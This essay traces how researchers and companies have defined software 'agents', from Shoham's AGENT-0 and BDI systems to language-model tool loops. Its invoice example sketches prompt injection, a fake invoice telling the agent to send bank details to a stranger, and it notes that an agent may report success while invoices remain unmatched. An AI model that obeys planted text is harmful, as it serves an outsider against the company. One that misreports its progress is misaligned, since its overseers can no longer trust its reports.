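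Flexibility can itself be interpreted strictly or loosely. Wooldridge points out that any ordinary procedure in a language such as Pascal is goal-directed in a sense, because the programmer wrote it to produce a certain result. By that standard, even the payroll program would qualify. He considers it hard to build a system that pursues a goal systematically but detects when its plan has stopped working or the goal no longer matters, and he adds that few human managers are good at this. He also thinks real social ability involves negotiating and cooperating with others who have their own agendas, not just exchanging data, as computers do constantly. The programs that haggled over second-hand CDs on Kasbah did some of this, but xbiff doesn't do any.

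IBM's definition covers only software, so it excludes a thermostat made of a metal strip and a switch. It might include a programmable thermostat, which stores the temperature its owner wants. Bent does not discuss plain thermostats, but one that only reacts to the temperature would fail her planning requirement. She counts a robot vacuum cleaner as an agent because it finds its way around a home, remembers the layout and returns to its charger when the battery is low.

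In *Agent Theories, Architectures, and Languages*, a survey prepared for a 1994 workshop, Wooldridge and Jennings first try to define an agent as something that acts autonomously and rationally. It is autonomous if it operates without direct intervention or guidance, and rational if it maximises its performance according to some measure. They give the example of a transistor, which meets both conditions. No one guides it from moment to moment, and if the measure is whether it conducts current when signalled to, a working transistor does as well as possible. Anyone can propose a measure, so nearly every device that works is rational by some measure.

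The survey also raises a difficulty about action, using an example from the philosopher John Searle. In 1914 Gavrilo Princip pulled a trigger, fired a gun, killed Archduke Ferdinand and, arguably, started the First World War. Each seems a valid description of the same event, so it is unclear what an agent has to do to have acted.

Wooldridge and Jennings then consider restricting the word to "high-level" systems, those that manipulate symbols and perhaps reason explicitly. This rules out transistors and thermostats, but also Rodney Brooks's robots, which did impressive things for the time without that kind of reasoning, and which few AI researchers would have wanted to exclude. They end up defining an agent instead as something that appears to have beliefs and desires.

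Their weak notion of the following year does exclude the transistor, which takes no initiative and doesn't interact with other agents. Franklin and Graesser's definition excludes a transistor on its own, but not one in a circuit that feeds its output back to its input, because it then affects what it senses. They accept that whether something is an agent can depend on its surroundings, and say that a robot with only visual sensors is not an agent in a place without light.

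### A "noise" term

Carl Hewitt remarked at a workshop that the question "What is an agent?" embarrasses agent researchers in the way that "What is intelligence?" embarrasses AI researchers in general. Wooldridge and Jennings, who report the remark in their 1995 survey, say that disagreement about terminology hardly matters if many people are building useful applications. But they also warn that without some discussion, "agent" might become a "noise" term, open to abuse and misuse, which would confuse the research community.

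Bent quotes the warning and thinks something like this has now happened. She describes two papers about "agents" from one prominent AI conference. In the first, a hierarchy of language models makes medical decisions. In the second, agents learn to play hide and seek and find treasure through reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error with rewards. Companies also define the word differently. Anthropic reserves it for systems in which language models direct their own processes and tool use. The software company LangChain applies it to any system that uses a language model to decide which step an application takes next (its control flow). A program in which a model reads a complaint and picks one of two fixed procedures is an agent by LangChain's definition, but probably not by Anthropic's.

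Bent is concerned that people who design benchmarks for agents each test whichever properties they associate with the word, which makes the results hard to compare. She also expects the confusion to spread to policy, where officials may adopt a definition that researchers have abandoned or never shared.

Bent's remedy is to check first that a system meets the three minimum requirements, and then to grade it on five dimensions: how it interacts with its environment, how complex its goals are, how well it keeps track of things over time, how it learns, and how autonomous it is. She calls the quality being graded "agenticness". She avoids "agency" because in philosophy and sociology that word means intentional, meaningful action in a social or moral setting, and she does not want to suggest that a system with a high grade is capable of it. IBM was less careful in 1996, when it defined "agency"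 as the degree of autonomy and authority an agent has, which meant that a user could increase a program's agency by giving it her password.

Bent's choice of word is an improvement, but her requirements are less firm than they look. She excludes static expert systems, which answer questions from a fixed store of knowledge, partly because they cannot learn. But learning is not one of her three requirements, and the vacuum cleaner she accepts can't learn either. She treats language models with access to tools as an edge case. They may qualify if their effect on the environment is "genuine" and their behaviour goes beyond "simple pattern matching", but she offers no test for either condition. Bent acknowledges that researchers still need to develop quantitative measures. Until they do, the original problem remains, because two people could apply her framework to the same product and disagree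 about whether it is an agent.

In *Agentic AI and Multiagentic* (2025), Vicent Botti, an AI researcher in Valencia, argues that people have given old ideas a new name. He traces "agentic" to psychology, especially to Albert Bandura, who used it in the 1980s for people's capacity to act intentionally and control their own lives, which is nearly the reverse of Milgram's usage. Businesses now use "agentic AI" for systems that take a broad goal, break it into smaller tasks and carry them out with little supervision. Botti says researchers have called such systems intelligent agents since the 1990s. One of his examples is a home energy system that IBM presents as agentic AI, in which separate agents run the heating, lights and appliances to save energy across the home. Botti considers it an ordinary multi-agent system.

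He grants that language models have added something. An older agent could typically choose only from plans that programmers had written, whereas a language model can interpret an arbitrary instruction and divide it into steps. But he fears that developers who don't recognise the older field will spend years solving its problems again, such as how agents from different makers should communicate. Researchers designed languages for this in the 1990s, but many current systems have their agents write to each other in plain English.

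Botti makes a good case that the designs are continuous with earlier ones. He is less convincing when he writes that by the 2020s AI researchers deeply understood what agency in a system consists of, because their definitions disagreed about whether a thermostat is an agent. His own article illustrates the problem. He defines an agent as a system capable of "flexible" autonomous action, which is essentially the definition from which Jennings and colleagues concluded that thermostats are not agents. He then gives the example of "a thermostat agent", which perceives the temperature and "decides" (his quotation marks) whether to turn on the heater. He also says that agency in the strict sense involves acting with intention, but none of the properties he lists would show that a thermostat has intentions.

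### What the definitions were for

Franklin and Graesser wanted a vocabulary researchers could use to classify their systems, much as biologists classify animals. They divide agents into biological, robotic and computational ones, and computational agents into software agents and artificial life. Software agents include programs for particular tasks, programs for entertainment, and computer viruses. A definition that includes thermostats can still serve this purpose. Franklin and Graesser admit that the resulting class is too large to be useful, and expect researchers to narrow it by adding properties such as learning or the ability to move between machines.

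Russell and Norvig wanted to teach design, so they advise listing a program's percepts, actions, goals and environment before writing it. For a refinery controller, the percepts are temperature and pressure readings, the actions are opening and closing valves and adjusting the temperature, and the goals are purity, yield and safety. They explain in a footnote that the goals need not be represented inside the agent, since they only describe the standard for judging the design. An engineer can therefore fill in the list without deciding whether the controller wants pure oil.

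Jennings and colleagues likewise present agents as a way of analysing, designing and building complex software, from mail filters to air-traffic control. Their requirements can be read as ways to distinguish agents from other types of software. An agent has to interact directly with its environment, unlike MYCIN, a medical expert system that received its information from a human user and gave advice in return. An agent also has to control its own behaviour, unlike the objects of object-oriented programming, which bundle data with operations on that data. Wooldridge explains that once a programmer has made one of an object's operations public, other parts of the program can call it at any time, and the object cannot refuse.

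The distinctions guide the people who plan a system, but they need not correspond to anything in the finished code. According to Jennings and colleagues, programmers could in principle design a system entirely in terms of agents and then build it without any corresponding software structures, although this would be unusual at best.

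## Programs described in terms of beliefs and commitments

In the early 1990s Shoham proposed agent-oriented programming, in which a programmer specifies what a program believes, what it can do and how it takes on commitments to others. This goes well beyond the weak notion of an agent, and it is probably that decade's best case for calling software an agent in more than the delegate sense. People who act for reasons have beliefs and intentions, so if a program really had them too, it would be hard to deny that it was something like an actor.

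In Shoham's sense, an agent's state consists of beliefs, capabilities and commitments. Its beliefs can be about the world or about other agents. A commitment is always made to somebody, and a decision is a commitment the agent makes to itself. Shoham requires an agent to have consistent beliefs and consistent commitments, and to commit only to what it believes it can do. Beliefs and commitments persist until something removes them. An agent can cancel its own decisions, but it can't release itself from a commitment to somebody else just by changing its mind. In one of Shoham's scenarios, a welding robot turns down an urgent job because it has promised to weld another worker's cars. That worker refuses to release it, and the factory's coordinating program has to overrule him.

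Desires are missing from this list because Shoham deliberately left motivation out. He says that a commitment in his sense reflects "absolutely no motivation of the agent", which makes it more like a scheduled action than a resolution.

### An airline clerk with two rules

In AGENT-0, the small language Shoham built to try out the idea, an agent can send a message to inform another agent of a fact, request an action, or cancel an earlier request. (A question is a request to be informed of something.) At regular intervals, the interpreter, which runs AGENT-0 programs, reads new messages and updates the agent's beliefs and commitments, then carries out the commitments that are due. The programmer supplies initial beliefs, a list of capabilities, and rules for taking on new commitments.

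Shoham's sample program does the job of an airline clerk. It starts with beliefs about the timetable and about the number of seats left on each flight. One of its two rules commits it to answering passengers' questions when its beliefs contain the answer. The other treats a reservation as a commitment to issue a boarding pass later. In simplified notation, it looks like this:

```
ON REQUEST from customer: boarding pass for (passenger, flight, time)
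IF   BELIEFS contain: seats left on flight > 0
AND  COMMITMENTS contain no other pass for passenger at that time
THEN COMMIT to self:      reduce seats left by 1
     COMMIT to customer:  issue the pass one hour before departure
```

On 1 March a passenger, Smith, asks which flights go from San Francisco to New York on 18 April. The question matches the rule about answering, so the interpreter adds a commitment to reply and sends Smith the list of flights when the reply is due. Smith then requests a pass for the 8:30 flight. That flight is full, so the condition about seats fails and the interpreter adds no commitment. The program has no rule for announcing refusals, so Smith finds out only if he asks whether the airline has committed itself.

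His next request, for the ten o'clock flight, meets both conditions. The interpreter adds two commitments. It carries out the one about the seat count almost immediately and keeps the other for seven weeks. At nine o'clock on 18 April, Smith tells the program that he is present. The interpreter adds this to the beliefs and finds that the commitment to Smith is due. It then checks that the beliefs include both Smith's presence and the flight, and issues the pass.

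Shoham describes AGENT-0 agents as "completely gullible" because they accept every fact that anyone tells them. A human clerk might want to see Smith or his passport, but Smith could apparently have got onto the full flight by first telling the program that the flight had seats left.

Shoham adapted the example from McCarthy. He introduces the passenger and the clerk's supervisor as humans and the clerk as a program, but then wonders whether it is the other way around, or whether all three are programs. The messages and commitments would be the same in each case.

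### Beliefs, desires and intentions

The airline program cannot make plans, because an AGENT-0 agent can commit only to actions it can carry out directly. Belief-desire-intention (BDI) systems can choose among plans and keep to the one they have chosen. *BDI Agents* (Rao and Georgeff, 1995) explains the design using an air-traffic system then on trial at Sydney airport. The system ran up to seventy or eighty agents at once, including one for each arriving aircraft and others for jobs such as modelling the wind and working out the landing order.

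The beliefs of such a system are its information about the environment, such as wind reports from a few aircraft. Rao and Georgeff say that a database, a set of logical expressions or even a variable can hold this information. The system's desires are its objectives, which may conflict. For example, it might be impossible to land one aircraft at 19:00 and another at 19:01 while also making the best use of the runway. Rao and Georgeff use "goals" more strictly, for desires that the system has chosen and that are consistent with one another. Its intentions are the courses of action it has currently adopted. The system also has a library of plans that people have written for it. Each plan contains a series of steps or subgoals, the event that triggers it, and the conditions that must hold before it can start.

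Rao and Georgeff argue that a program needs intentions as well as beliefs and desires because circumstances can change while it is calculating or acting. A program that recalculated the best landing order after every change in the wind might never finish in time to use it. A conventional program would carry on with its original order even when this no longer made sense. If a program stores its chosen order as an intention, it can keep to that order until something important changes. The idea comes from the philosopher Michael Bratman, who argues that intentions are partial plans to which people commit themselves, and that they cannot be reduced to beliefs and desires.

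Slightly simplified, the control loop runs as follows:

```
repeat:
    options = plans that respond to the events in the queue
    chosen  = deliberate(options)
    add chosen to INTENTIONS
    if an intended action is due now, do it
    add new outside events to the queue
    drop DESIRES and INTENTIONS that have succeeded
    drop DESIRES and INTENTIONS that are now impossible
```

*Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (Rao and Georgeff, 1991) distinguishes three policies for when an agent drops an intention. Suppose that an agent intends to land an aircraft at 19:00. A blindly committed agent keeps this intention until it believes that the aircraft has landed. A single-minded agent also drops it if it no longer believes that a landing at 19:00 is possible, perhaps because of a headwind. An open-minded agent also drops it if the landing is no longer one of its goals.

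They state each policy as an axiom in a logic of possible futures. With words in place of some of the symbols, the axiom for a single-minded agent is:

INTEND(inevitably, eventually p) → inevitably [ INTEND(inevitably, eventually p) until ( BEL(p) or not BEL(possibly, eventually p) ) ]

Here INTEND and BEL stand for what the agent intends and believes, "inevitably" means in every possible future, and "possibly" means in at least one. The Sydney program that set the landing order was single-minded. It kept to an order until it believed all aircraft had landed, or until it no longer believed the next one could arrive on time. If the wind changed but every aircraft could still meet its assigned time, the program did not recalculate the order.

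The logic captures some subtle features of ordinary intention. For example, an agent can intend to have a tooth filled, and believe that this always hurts, without intending the pain. One theorem is that a blindly committed agent will eventually believe it has achieved what it intends. This follows because an axiom requires an agent to give up every intention at some point, and a blindly committed agent gives one up only when it believes it has succeeded. Rao and Georgeff point out that the result doesn't depend on whether the agent acts on its intentions. To prove that the agent actually succeeds, they have to add the assumption that its beliefs are true.

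Few developers outside the research community took up these languages. In *An Agent Programming Manifesto*, Logan collects evidence from several surveys. In one from 2008, which received only 25 responses, at most 24 percent of the projects had used a BDI language. A 2014 survey identified 46 mature applications of agent technology, of which only about 10 percent clearly ran on a BDI platform, though the true figure may be higher because information was missing for some applications. Logan notes that by 2016 developers were already building the kind of application researchers had designed these languages for, such as autonomous vehicles and robots, but were using other languages.

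### What the labels establish

A programmer can call a part of a program anything she likes, which is a more serious worry about these descriptions than low adoption, since low adoption doesn't show that they were wrong. The AI researcher Drew McDermott had complained about this in 1976, in "Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity". He called the habit "wishful mnemonics", which the programmers' magazine Dr. Dobb's explains as naming things after what you would like the program to do. His example, which the online note *wishful mnemonics* (2023) takes from the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, is a researcher who calls the main loop of his program "UNDERSTAND". McDermott says that until proven innocent, this researcher is "merely begging the question", and that he is most likely to mislead himself. McDermott advised him to call the loop "G0034" instead, and see whether he could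 still convince anybody that it understood something.

The essay *Truly Part of You* gives another of McDermott's examples. A program might represent the fact that happiness is a state of mind by linking a HAPPINESS symbol to a STATE-OF-MIND symbol. If the second symbol is renamed G1073, the program contains only the information that happiness is a G1073, which is much less impressive.

To apply the same test to the airline program, suppose we rename its table of beliefs F112 and its table of commitments F358. Under the reservation rule, if F112 shows a free seat and F358 contains no clashing entry, the program should add two entries to F358. Described this way, it sounds like ordinary booking software, though it would confirm the same reservations and print the same boarding passes as before.

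Shoham anticipated this objection, and F112 and F358 are his own examples of meaningless names. He agreed that if the labels were arbitrary, one might as well swap "belief" and "commitment". He set three conditions for using a mental term. There must be a precise theory of the mental category, with a clear meaning that roughly matches the everyday one. Whoever uses the term must show that the relevant part of the machine obeys the theory. And the theory must be of real use in analysing or designing the machine.

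He modeled his approach on research into networks of processors. Engineers found themselves reasoning that one processor would not send the next message because it knew that another did not yet know the network was working again. To make this precise, researchers defined a processor as knowing a fact if the fact holds in every state the whole network could be in, under its rules, while that processor's own internal state is the same as it is now. This definition obeys a standard logic of knowledge, and researchers used it to prove things about networks. They could in principle have done without the word "knows", but the statements would have become long and hard to follow.

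This logic does not match everyday knowledge exactly, because under it, a processor knows everything that follows from what it knows. Shoham considered this harmless when the reasoning is simple. The logic would be useless in cryptography, where security depends on conclusions that an eavesdropper could draw in principle but cannot work out in practice.

By these standards, the labels in AGENT-0 reflect real differences in how the program works. New facts go into the table of beliefs, and the interpreter carries out the entries in the table of commitments, so swapping the two would break the program. The BDI vocabulary was also useful in practice. Rao and Georgeff report that when plans replaced FORTRAN rules in an air combat simulation, the time needed to change the pilots' tactics fell from two months to less than a day.

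This answers the charge of arbitrary naming, but it does not show that the program has beliefs in the everyday sense. Shoham's conditions require only a rough match, and whoever uses the theory judges whether it is close enough for the purpose. A match good enough for booking flights might leave out most of what matters about belief in a person, such as the ability to doubt what somebody says.

Shoham acknowledged that "agenthood is in the mind of the programmer", and that something is an agent because somebody has chosen to analyse and control it in mental terms. The same airline program could therefore be an agent for a programmer who thinks of its commitments, but not for one who thinks of its database entries. Lanier reached a similar conclusion about users, but he took it as a reason to stop talking about agents, whereas Shoham thought that analysing programs in mental terms was often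 a good choice.

He also hoped to apply such descriptions to devices that nobody had designed with beliefs in mind, such as cameras and cars, but expected this to be difficult. "Who is to say where in the camera lie the beliefs?" he asked. They might be in the state of one component or in a complicated sequence of changes. He suggested that somebody specify some of the beliefs in advance, for instance by stipulating what the camera believes when its light meter gives a certain reading.

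### The light switch

Shoham held that anything can be described as having a mental state, even a light switch. One can treat the switch as a very cooperative agent that can transmit current at will and does so whenever it believes we want it to. We tell it what we want by flicking it. Shoham considered this description coherent but said that "it does not buy us anything", because we already understand the switch well enough to describe it more simply, in mechanical terms.

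Shoham took from McCarthy the distinction between whether ascribing beliefs to a machine is legitimate and whether it is useful. In the passage Shoham quotes, McCarthy says that an ascription is legitimate if it conveys the same information about a machine as it would about a person, and useful if it helps us understand the machine's structure, predict its behavior, or repair it. McCarthy added that ascribing beliefs is most straightforward for machines we understand, such as thermostats, but most useful for things whose structure we know very incompletely.

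The usefulness of such a description depends partly on the observer, which is awkward for anyone who wants to use the distinction to find out which programs are agents. Wooldridge and Jennings observe that the more we know about a system, the less we need to explain it in terms of beliefs and desires. They concede that even a full technical description may be impractical to use, for example when someone wants to know why clicking an icon opened a menu. Shoham compares the decline of explanations based on beliefs and desires to the development of children, who at around four to six may say that clouds move because they follow us around, and later explain the same clouds differently.

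### Is there more to having beliefs?

The philosopher Daniel Dennett, on whom both Shoham and Wooldridge and Jennings draw, gave this way of describing things its usual name, the intentional stance. *Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) considers how a person might predict a chess computer's moves. She could take the physical stance and trace the electrical signals through the machine, but this would take far too long, though it would work in principle. She could take the design stance and follow the program's instructions, assuming that nothing breaks. But even in 1971 the best chess programs were too complicated for their own designers to predict this way. Her best hope was to take the intentional stance and ask what the most rational move would be for a player with the computer's information and the goal of winning.

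Dennett defined an intentional system as one whose behaviour people can explain and predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. He did not claim at that point that the computer really had beliefs. He said that people could call them "belief-analogues" or "Intentional whatnots" if they preferred, since the predictions would be the same.

Ten years later, Dennett (1981) went further in *True Believers*. He argues that anything whose behaviour this strategy predicts reliably and "voluminously" is a believer "in the fullest sense of the word", and that there is nothing more to having beliefs, even for people. If he is right, once we grant that a program behaves exactly as if it had beliefs over a wide range of situations, there is no further question of whether it really has them.

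An obvious objection is that the strategy works on everything. Dennett's example is the lectern in his lecture room, which stays put, just as it would if it believed it was at the centre of the civilised world and wanted above all to stay there. He replies, much as Shoham does about the light switch, that we already knew what the lectern would do and chose the beliefs and desires to fit.

But this seems to make belief depend on the observer again. Engineers don't need the intentional stance to predict a thermostat, and sufficiently clever Martians might not need it to predict us. Dennett imagines Martians who can calculate the movement of every particle in a stockbroker as he orders 500 shares in General Motors. They would predict the exact motions of his fingers on the telephone, but they would miss that countless other movements, by other people, would have placed the same order and had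 the same effect on the market. Dennett says that this pattern exists whether or not anybody needs it to make predictions. We can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but how well it works is an objective fact.

This is a serious argument, so one can't dismiss talk of a program's beliefs merely by calling it a convenient way of speaking. But the argument doesn't support the programmer's labels. For Dennett, whether a program has beliefs doesn't depend on whether it has a table called BELIEFS.

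The programs of the 1990s may also have had few beliefs by Dennett's standard. He would credit a simple thermostat with about half a dozen at most, and thinks even these are hardly about heat, since the same device with different attachments could control the water level in a tank. To have beliefs about a particular room and its temperature, it would need so many more ways of sensing and acting on its surroundings that it would work in practically no other setting. The airline program is not much better off than the thermostat, since its two rules could hand out theatre tickets if somebody replaced the flights in its tables with performances. The Sydney system would be harder to adapt to another use, because its plans concerned flight paths, speeds and winds, but it still had only limited ways of detecting or affecting these.

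The philosopher Jonathan Bennett, who was broadly sympathetic to Dennett, looked for a condition that would exclude the thermostat. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, he describes an animal that seeks food in many ways, in response to many different sensory inputs. Physiology alone is unlikely to reveal anything that these behaviours share and the animal's other behaviours lack. Saying that the animal wants food does unite them, so it adds to our understanding. A thermostat closes its switch in the same way every time, so its mechanism already explains what its actions have in common, and saying that it wants a warmer room adds nothing.

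The airline program fails this condition too, since a single rule accounts for all its reservations. The Sydney system is more interesting because it could get an aircraft down on time by changing its speed, lengthening or shortening its path, or making it wait, and the goal of landing on time connects these methods. But an engineer could find that connection without taking the intentional stance, by looking in the plan library, where somebody had written down what each plan was for.

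Even if a program did have beliefs and desires, that might not make it an agent. Wooldridge and Jennings think that being an intentional system is necessary for being an agent, and ask whether it is sufficient. The best answer they found was in a 1990 master's thesis by Shardlow, who had searched the cognitive science literature for what agents have in common. He concluded that there might be more to an agent than its capacity for beliefs and desires, but that if so, "it admits no unified account within cognitive science".

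## Autonomy of execution and how it is measured

Companies that sell language-model agents today talk more about autonomy than about beliefs and intentions. Mistral, a French AI company, describes its agents as "autonomous systems powered by large language models". Willison, who collects definitions of "agent", thinks this actually means standing instructions and a set of tools running in a loop. Both descriptions could be accurate, since a program can be autonomous in one respect and not in another. It helps to ask separately who starts a run, who chooses the steps, who approves them, who sets the goal, and who can change it.

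### Three ways to reconcile invoices

Suppose a small wholesaler receives about four hundred supplier invoices a month. Its bookkeeper has to reconcile them, which means matching each invoice with a payment from the company's bank account and finding the reason for any difference. In October the company paid £1,180 against an invoice for £1,200 because the supplier had deducted £20 for a broken crate and confirmed this by email.

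The oldest way to automate the job is a scheduled script. At 2 a.m. on the first of each month, the computer's scheduler starts a short program that compares invoice numbers and amounts and lists any mismatches. The £1,180 payment goes on the list, and the bookkeeper has to find the email herself. Even the scheduler could arguably be called an "agent". Barnard and Simon (2003), in *Three Paradigms of Rational Agency*, quote two researchers who observed in 1995 that the word can refer to something as trivial as the Unix "at" daemon, a background program that runs a command at a set time.

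A fixed workflow with a language model at one step does a little more. The program matches what it can, as before. For each payment left over, it sends the model the payment's reference and a list of unpaid invoices, asks which invoice the payment is probably for, and queues the answer for the bookkeeper. The model may well match "2207 less crate" to invoice 2207. But it cannot look for the email, because a programmer has fixed what happens before and after its step.

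With a language-model agent, the bookkeeper types "Reconcile October's invoices and explain any differences" and gives the model access to the ledger, the bank statement and the company's mailbox. The agent might search the mailbox for the supplier's name, find the email about the crate and draft a correction of £20. For the next payment, it might do something different that nobody had planned.

| | Scheduled script | Fixed workflow | Language-model agent |
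|---|---|---|---|
| Who starts the run? | A timer | A timer | The bookkeeper, or a timer |
| Who chooses the steps? | The programmer | The programmer | Mostly the model, within the limits of its tools |
| Who approves them? | Nobody, once the script is installed | The bookkeeper, from a queue | The bookkeeper, for whichever steps she has reserved |
| Who sets the goal? | The company, through the programmer | The company, through the programmer | The bookkeeper, in her prompt |
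| Who can change it? | Anyone who can edit the script | Anyone who can edit the workflow | The bookkeeper, and perhaps anyone whose text the model reads |

A ranking of these systems by how well they run unattended would put the script first, since it could still be running ten years after its author has left the company. The agent chooses far more of its own steps, but it may stop to ask for permission several times an hour. When OpenAI released Operator, a web-browsing agent, in January 2025, Willison noted that it frequently asked users to confirm its next action. OpenAI's demonstrators also took over the browser to enter credit card details.

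The bottom row of the table describes a problem specific to systems that take their instructions as text. The agent reads its goal as text, but it also reads emails and web pages, where a stranger may be able to insert instructions. For example, a fake invoice could contain a line telling the agent to send the company's bank details to a certain address. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) call this hijacking in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*. A hijacked agent still chooses its own steps, but it chooses them for the stranger, who has no permission from the company to use it.

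### Inside the loop

A language model by itself only turns one text into another. An ordinary program around it, which developers call a harness or scaffold, does the rest. Simplified, it works like this:

```
record = standing instructions + descriptions of the tools + the task
repeat:
    output = model(record)
    add output to record
    if output contains no tool call: show it to the user and stop
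    if the call needs approval: ask the user
    if the user refuses: add the refusal to record
    otherwise: run the tool and add its result to record
    if the limit on steps, time or cost is reached: stop
```

In the invoice case, the record starts with the company's standing instructions, a description of each tool and the bookkeeper's prompt. The model might first output a tool call, which is text in an agreed format that names a tool and specifies what to do with it, such as searching the ledger for October's invoices. The call does nothing until the harness reads it and runs the search. The harness then adds the result to the record and sends the whole record back to the model.

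Partway through the run, the record contains the £1,180 payment and the £1,200 invoice, and the model outputs a call to search the mailbox for "2207". The search returns the email about the crate, and the model then outputs a call to enter a £20 correction. The bookkeeper wants to approve any change to the ledger, so the harness prompts her before running the call. If she agrees, the harness enters the correction and adds a confirmation to the record. If she refuses, it records the refusal, and the model may try something else. The loop ends when the model outputs a summary with no tool call.

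In *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, Willison (2025) notes that the record of earlier steps works as short-term memory, because each new call builds on it. For long-term memory, he suggests adding tools that let the agent store notes and look them up later.

He also says that an agent's loop runs "to achieve a goal", by which he means that it has a stopping condition. But the harness stops the loop simply when the model's output contains no tool call or a limit has run out. If the model writes a positive summary while thirty invoices remain unmatched, the harness will still stop. A person or another program has to check whether the agent has achieved the goal.

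Developers can also put one loop inside another. Willison describes a research system from Anthropic in which a lead agent plans how to answer a user's question, then starts three to five others that search in parallel. The lead agent saves its plan outside the record because the model can take in only about 200,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time. Each of the other agents needs an objective, a format for its answer and clear limits on its task. Early versions sometimes started fifty of these agents for a simple question.

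Willison considered writing "a goal set by a user" in his definition, but left out "set by a user" because in systems like this one a model sets the goal for the other agents. Another program can therefore set an agent's goal, although here the lead agent is only dividing up a question that a person asked.

### What companies call an agent

Willison once asked people on Twitter to define "agent" and received 211 definitions, which a large language model (LLM) sorted into thirteen groups. By September 2025 he had settled on one: "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." Anthropic's Hannah Moran had given nearly the same definition at a conference that May. Willison had been irritated that day because speaker after speaker used the word without explaining it.

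Anthropic also contrasts agents with workflows. *Agentic Software Engineering* (Hassan, Li and colleagues, 2025) explains that in a workflow, a developer sets the order in which the models and tools run in advance, whereas an agent receives a high-level goal and works out how to reach it. By this standard, only the last of the three invoice systems is an agent.

The fixed workflow doesn't quite meet LangChain's wider definition either, because the program puts all of the model's answers in the same queue. It would be an agent under that definition if the model's answer determined whether the program settled an invoice immediately or left it to the bookkeeper.

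OpenAI has used several definitions. When Sam Altman, its chief executive, introduced Operator, he described agents as AI systems that "can do work for you independently". Press material from October 2025 describes them as doing work "independently on behalf of the user". Both descriptions combine the delegate sense of "agent" with autonomy of execution, and neither mentions how the system works. The scheduled script fits them except that it isn't AI. OpenAI's toolkit for developers is closer to the idea of tools in a loop, while the product the company launched as "ChatGPT agent" operates a web browser. Willison calls OpenAI the biggest single source of confusion about the word.

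None of these definitions requires an agent to have intentions or reasons for acting. Willison says that people have agency because they can form their own goals and intentions and answer for what they do, and that AI agents "can do nothing of the sort". His definition neither supports this claim nor counts against it, because it describes only how the software is put together.

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy said in October 2025 that an agent should be something like an employee or an intern, and that such agents were about a decade away. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* announced that the company had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Karpathy also wanted his intern to keep learning from what people told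 it, so he and OpenAI may not mean quite the same thing by "intern", but a decade now looks like a very cautious estimate.

### Plans, goals and motivations

Hassan and colleagues define "agency" and "autonomy" for software engineers, and their use of the words differs sharply from a philosopher's. They first define agency as the capacity to carry out plans towards a given goal, and autonomy as the capacity to formulate the goals. A few pages later, agency means executing a given plan and autonomy means forming the plan. The invoice agent forms its own plan for a goal that the bookkeeper has set, so it is autonomous by the later definition but not by the earlier one. The fixed workflow has what they call "high agency" because it follows a plan that somebody else made.

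The six-level scale for software tools helps explain the shift between the two definitions. A Level 3 tool receives a technical goal, such as adding a caching layer (a store of frequently used data), and turns it into a detailed plan of changes to the code. A Level 4 tool receives a broad mandate, such as ensuring the reliability of a payment service, and turns it into a list of technical goals. That list might well include adding a caching layer, which would be a goal for whoever writes the code but only a step in a plan for whoever keeps the payment service running. Somebody who says that a program "sets its own goals" may mean only that it breaks a large goal into smaller ones.

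In *A Formal Framework for Agency and Autonomy*, Luck and d'Inverno (1995) asked where such a chain of goals has to end. They sorted everything into a hierarchy written in Z, a software specification language based on set theory. An object has attributes and actions it can perform. An agent is an object with at least one goal, and an autonomous agent is an agent with at least one motivation.

A white china coffee cup is an object that can hold liquid. When someone stores coffee in it, it becomes her agent for that purpose. It would also be an agent if she used it upside down as a paperweight, as would a rock that a camper used to hammer in tent pegs. The goal belongs to the person, and Luck and d'Inverno say explicitly that the cup doesn't possess it. Being an agent is therefore temporary and depends on the observer. A waiter who sees a half-full cup of lemon tea must decide whether it is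 storing tea for someone or can be taken away.

Luck and d'Inverno counted the cup as an agent because they believed that acting *for* someone or something is what makes a thing an agent. Wooldridge and Jennings had quoted a dictionary entry for "agent" but omitted its second sense, "one who acts for another", which Luck and d'Inverno thought was the important one. They took this sense about as far as it can go, since the cup only has to stay upright and nobody has to give it permission.

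If every agent gets its goals from another agent, however, the chain never ends. Luck and d'Inverno concluded that some agents must generate their own goals, and that these agents need motivations, which are desires or preferences that lead to goals. Greed, for example, might lead to the goal of robbing a bank, but unlike a goal, it doesn't describe a state of affairs to bring about. On this view, ordinary programs are agents without motivations, and the people who write them are autonomous agents. In Anthropic's research system, the chain would run from the searching agents to the lead agent and end with the user, whose motivation is a desire to know something.

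Luck and d'Inverno regard autonomy as all or nothing, because a thing either has motivations or it doesn't. Running unattended for ten years brings a script no closer to having them. Their notion is therefore very different from autonomy of execution, although they don't always keep the two separate. Near the end of the paper, they say that whether a software assistant is autonomous depends partly on whether it can function independently of its user, which an unattended script can do.

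Luck and d'Inverno's example of an autonomous machine is a factory robot with three motivations, called achievement, hunger and self-preservation. It normally fits tyres to cars. If its power runs low, it may drop that goal and generate the goal of recharging, and if it is about to overheat, it can generate the goal of pausing. Luck and d'Inverno call the robot autonomous because it generates these goals in response to its environment and nobody imposes them.

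I don't think the example works as they want it to.

They define hunger in terms of maintaining power levels, and achievement in terms of fixing tyres to cars. Both are states of affairs that somebody could describe, so by their own account both are goals. McDermott's advice about wishful names seems to apply here. If "hunger" were called M3, we would say the robot has a rule for what to do when its battery runs down. Their account would also make the invoice agent autonomous if the bookkeeper told it to "keep the books in order", since it could generate new goals from that standing instruction every month.

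A defender of the robot could fairly reply that people did not choose their hunger either, which suggests that a motivation can be someone's own even if it came from elsewhere. But then the framework must explain what makes a motivation belong to the robot and not to its designers, and Luck and d'Inverno left open even the question of how motivations produce goals.

### Scales of autonomy

Most recent writers treat autonomy as a matter of degree. Mitchell and colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face propose five levels, based on how much of a program's behaviour the model's output determines.

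| Level | What the model determines | Invoice example |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about what the program does next | The program prints a summary written by the model |
| Router | Which of several fixed paths the program takes | The program settles an invoice or refers it to the bookkeeper, depending on the model's answer |
| Tool call | Which function runs, and with what inputs | The model picks one search of the ledger or the mailbox |
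| Multi-step agent | What to do next, and whether to continue | The agent works through October's payments |
| Fully autonomous agent | New code, which the system then runs | The agent writes a program to read an unfamiliar bank file |

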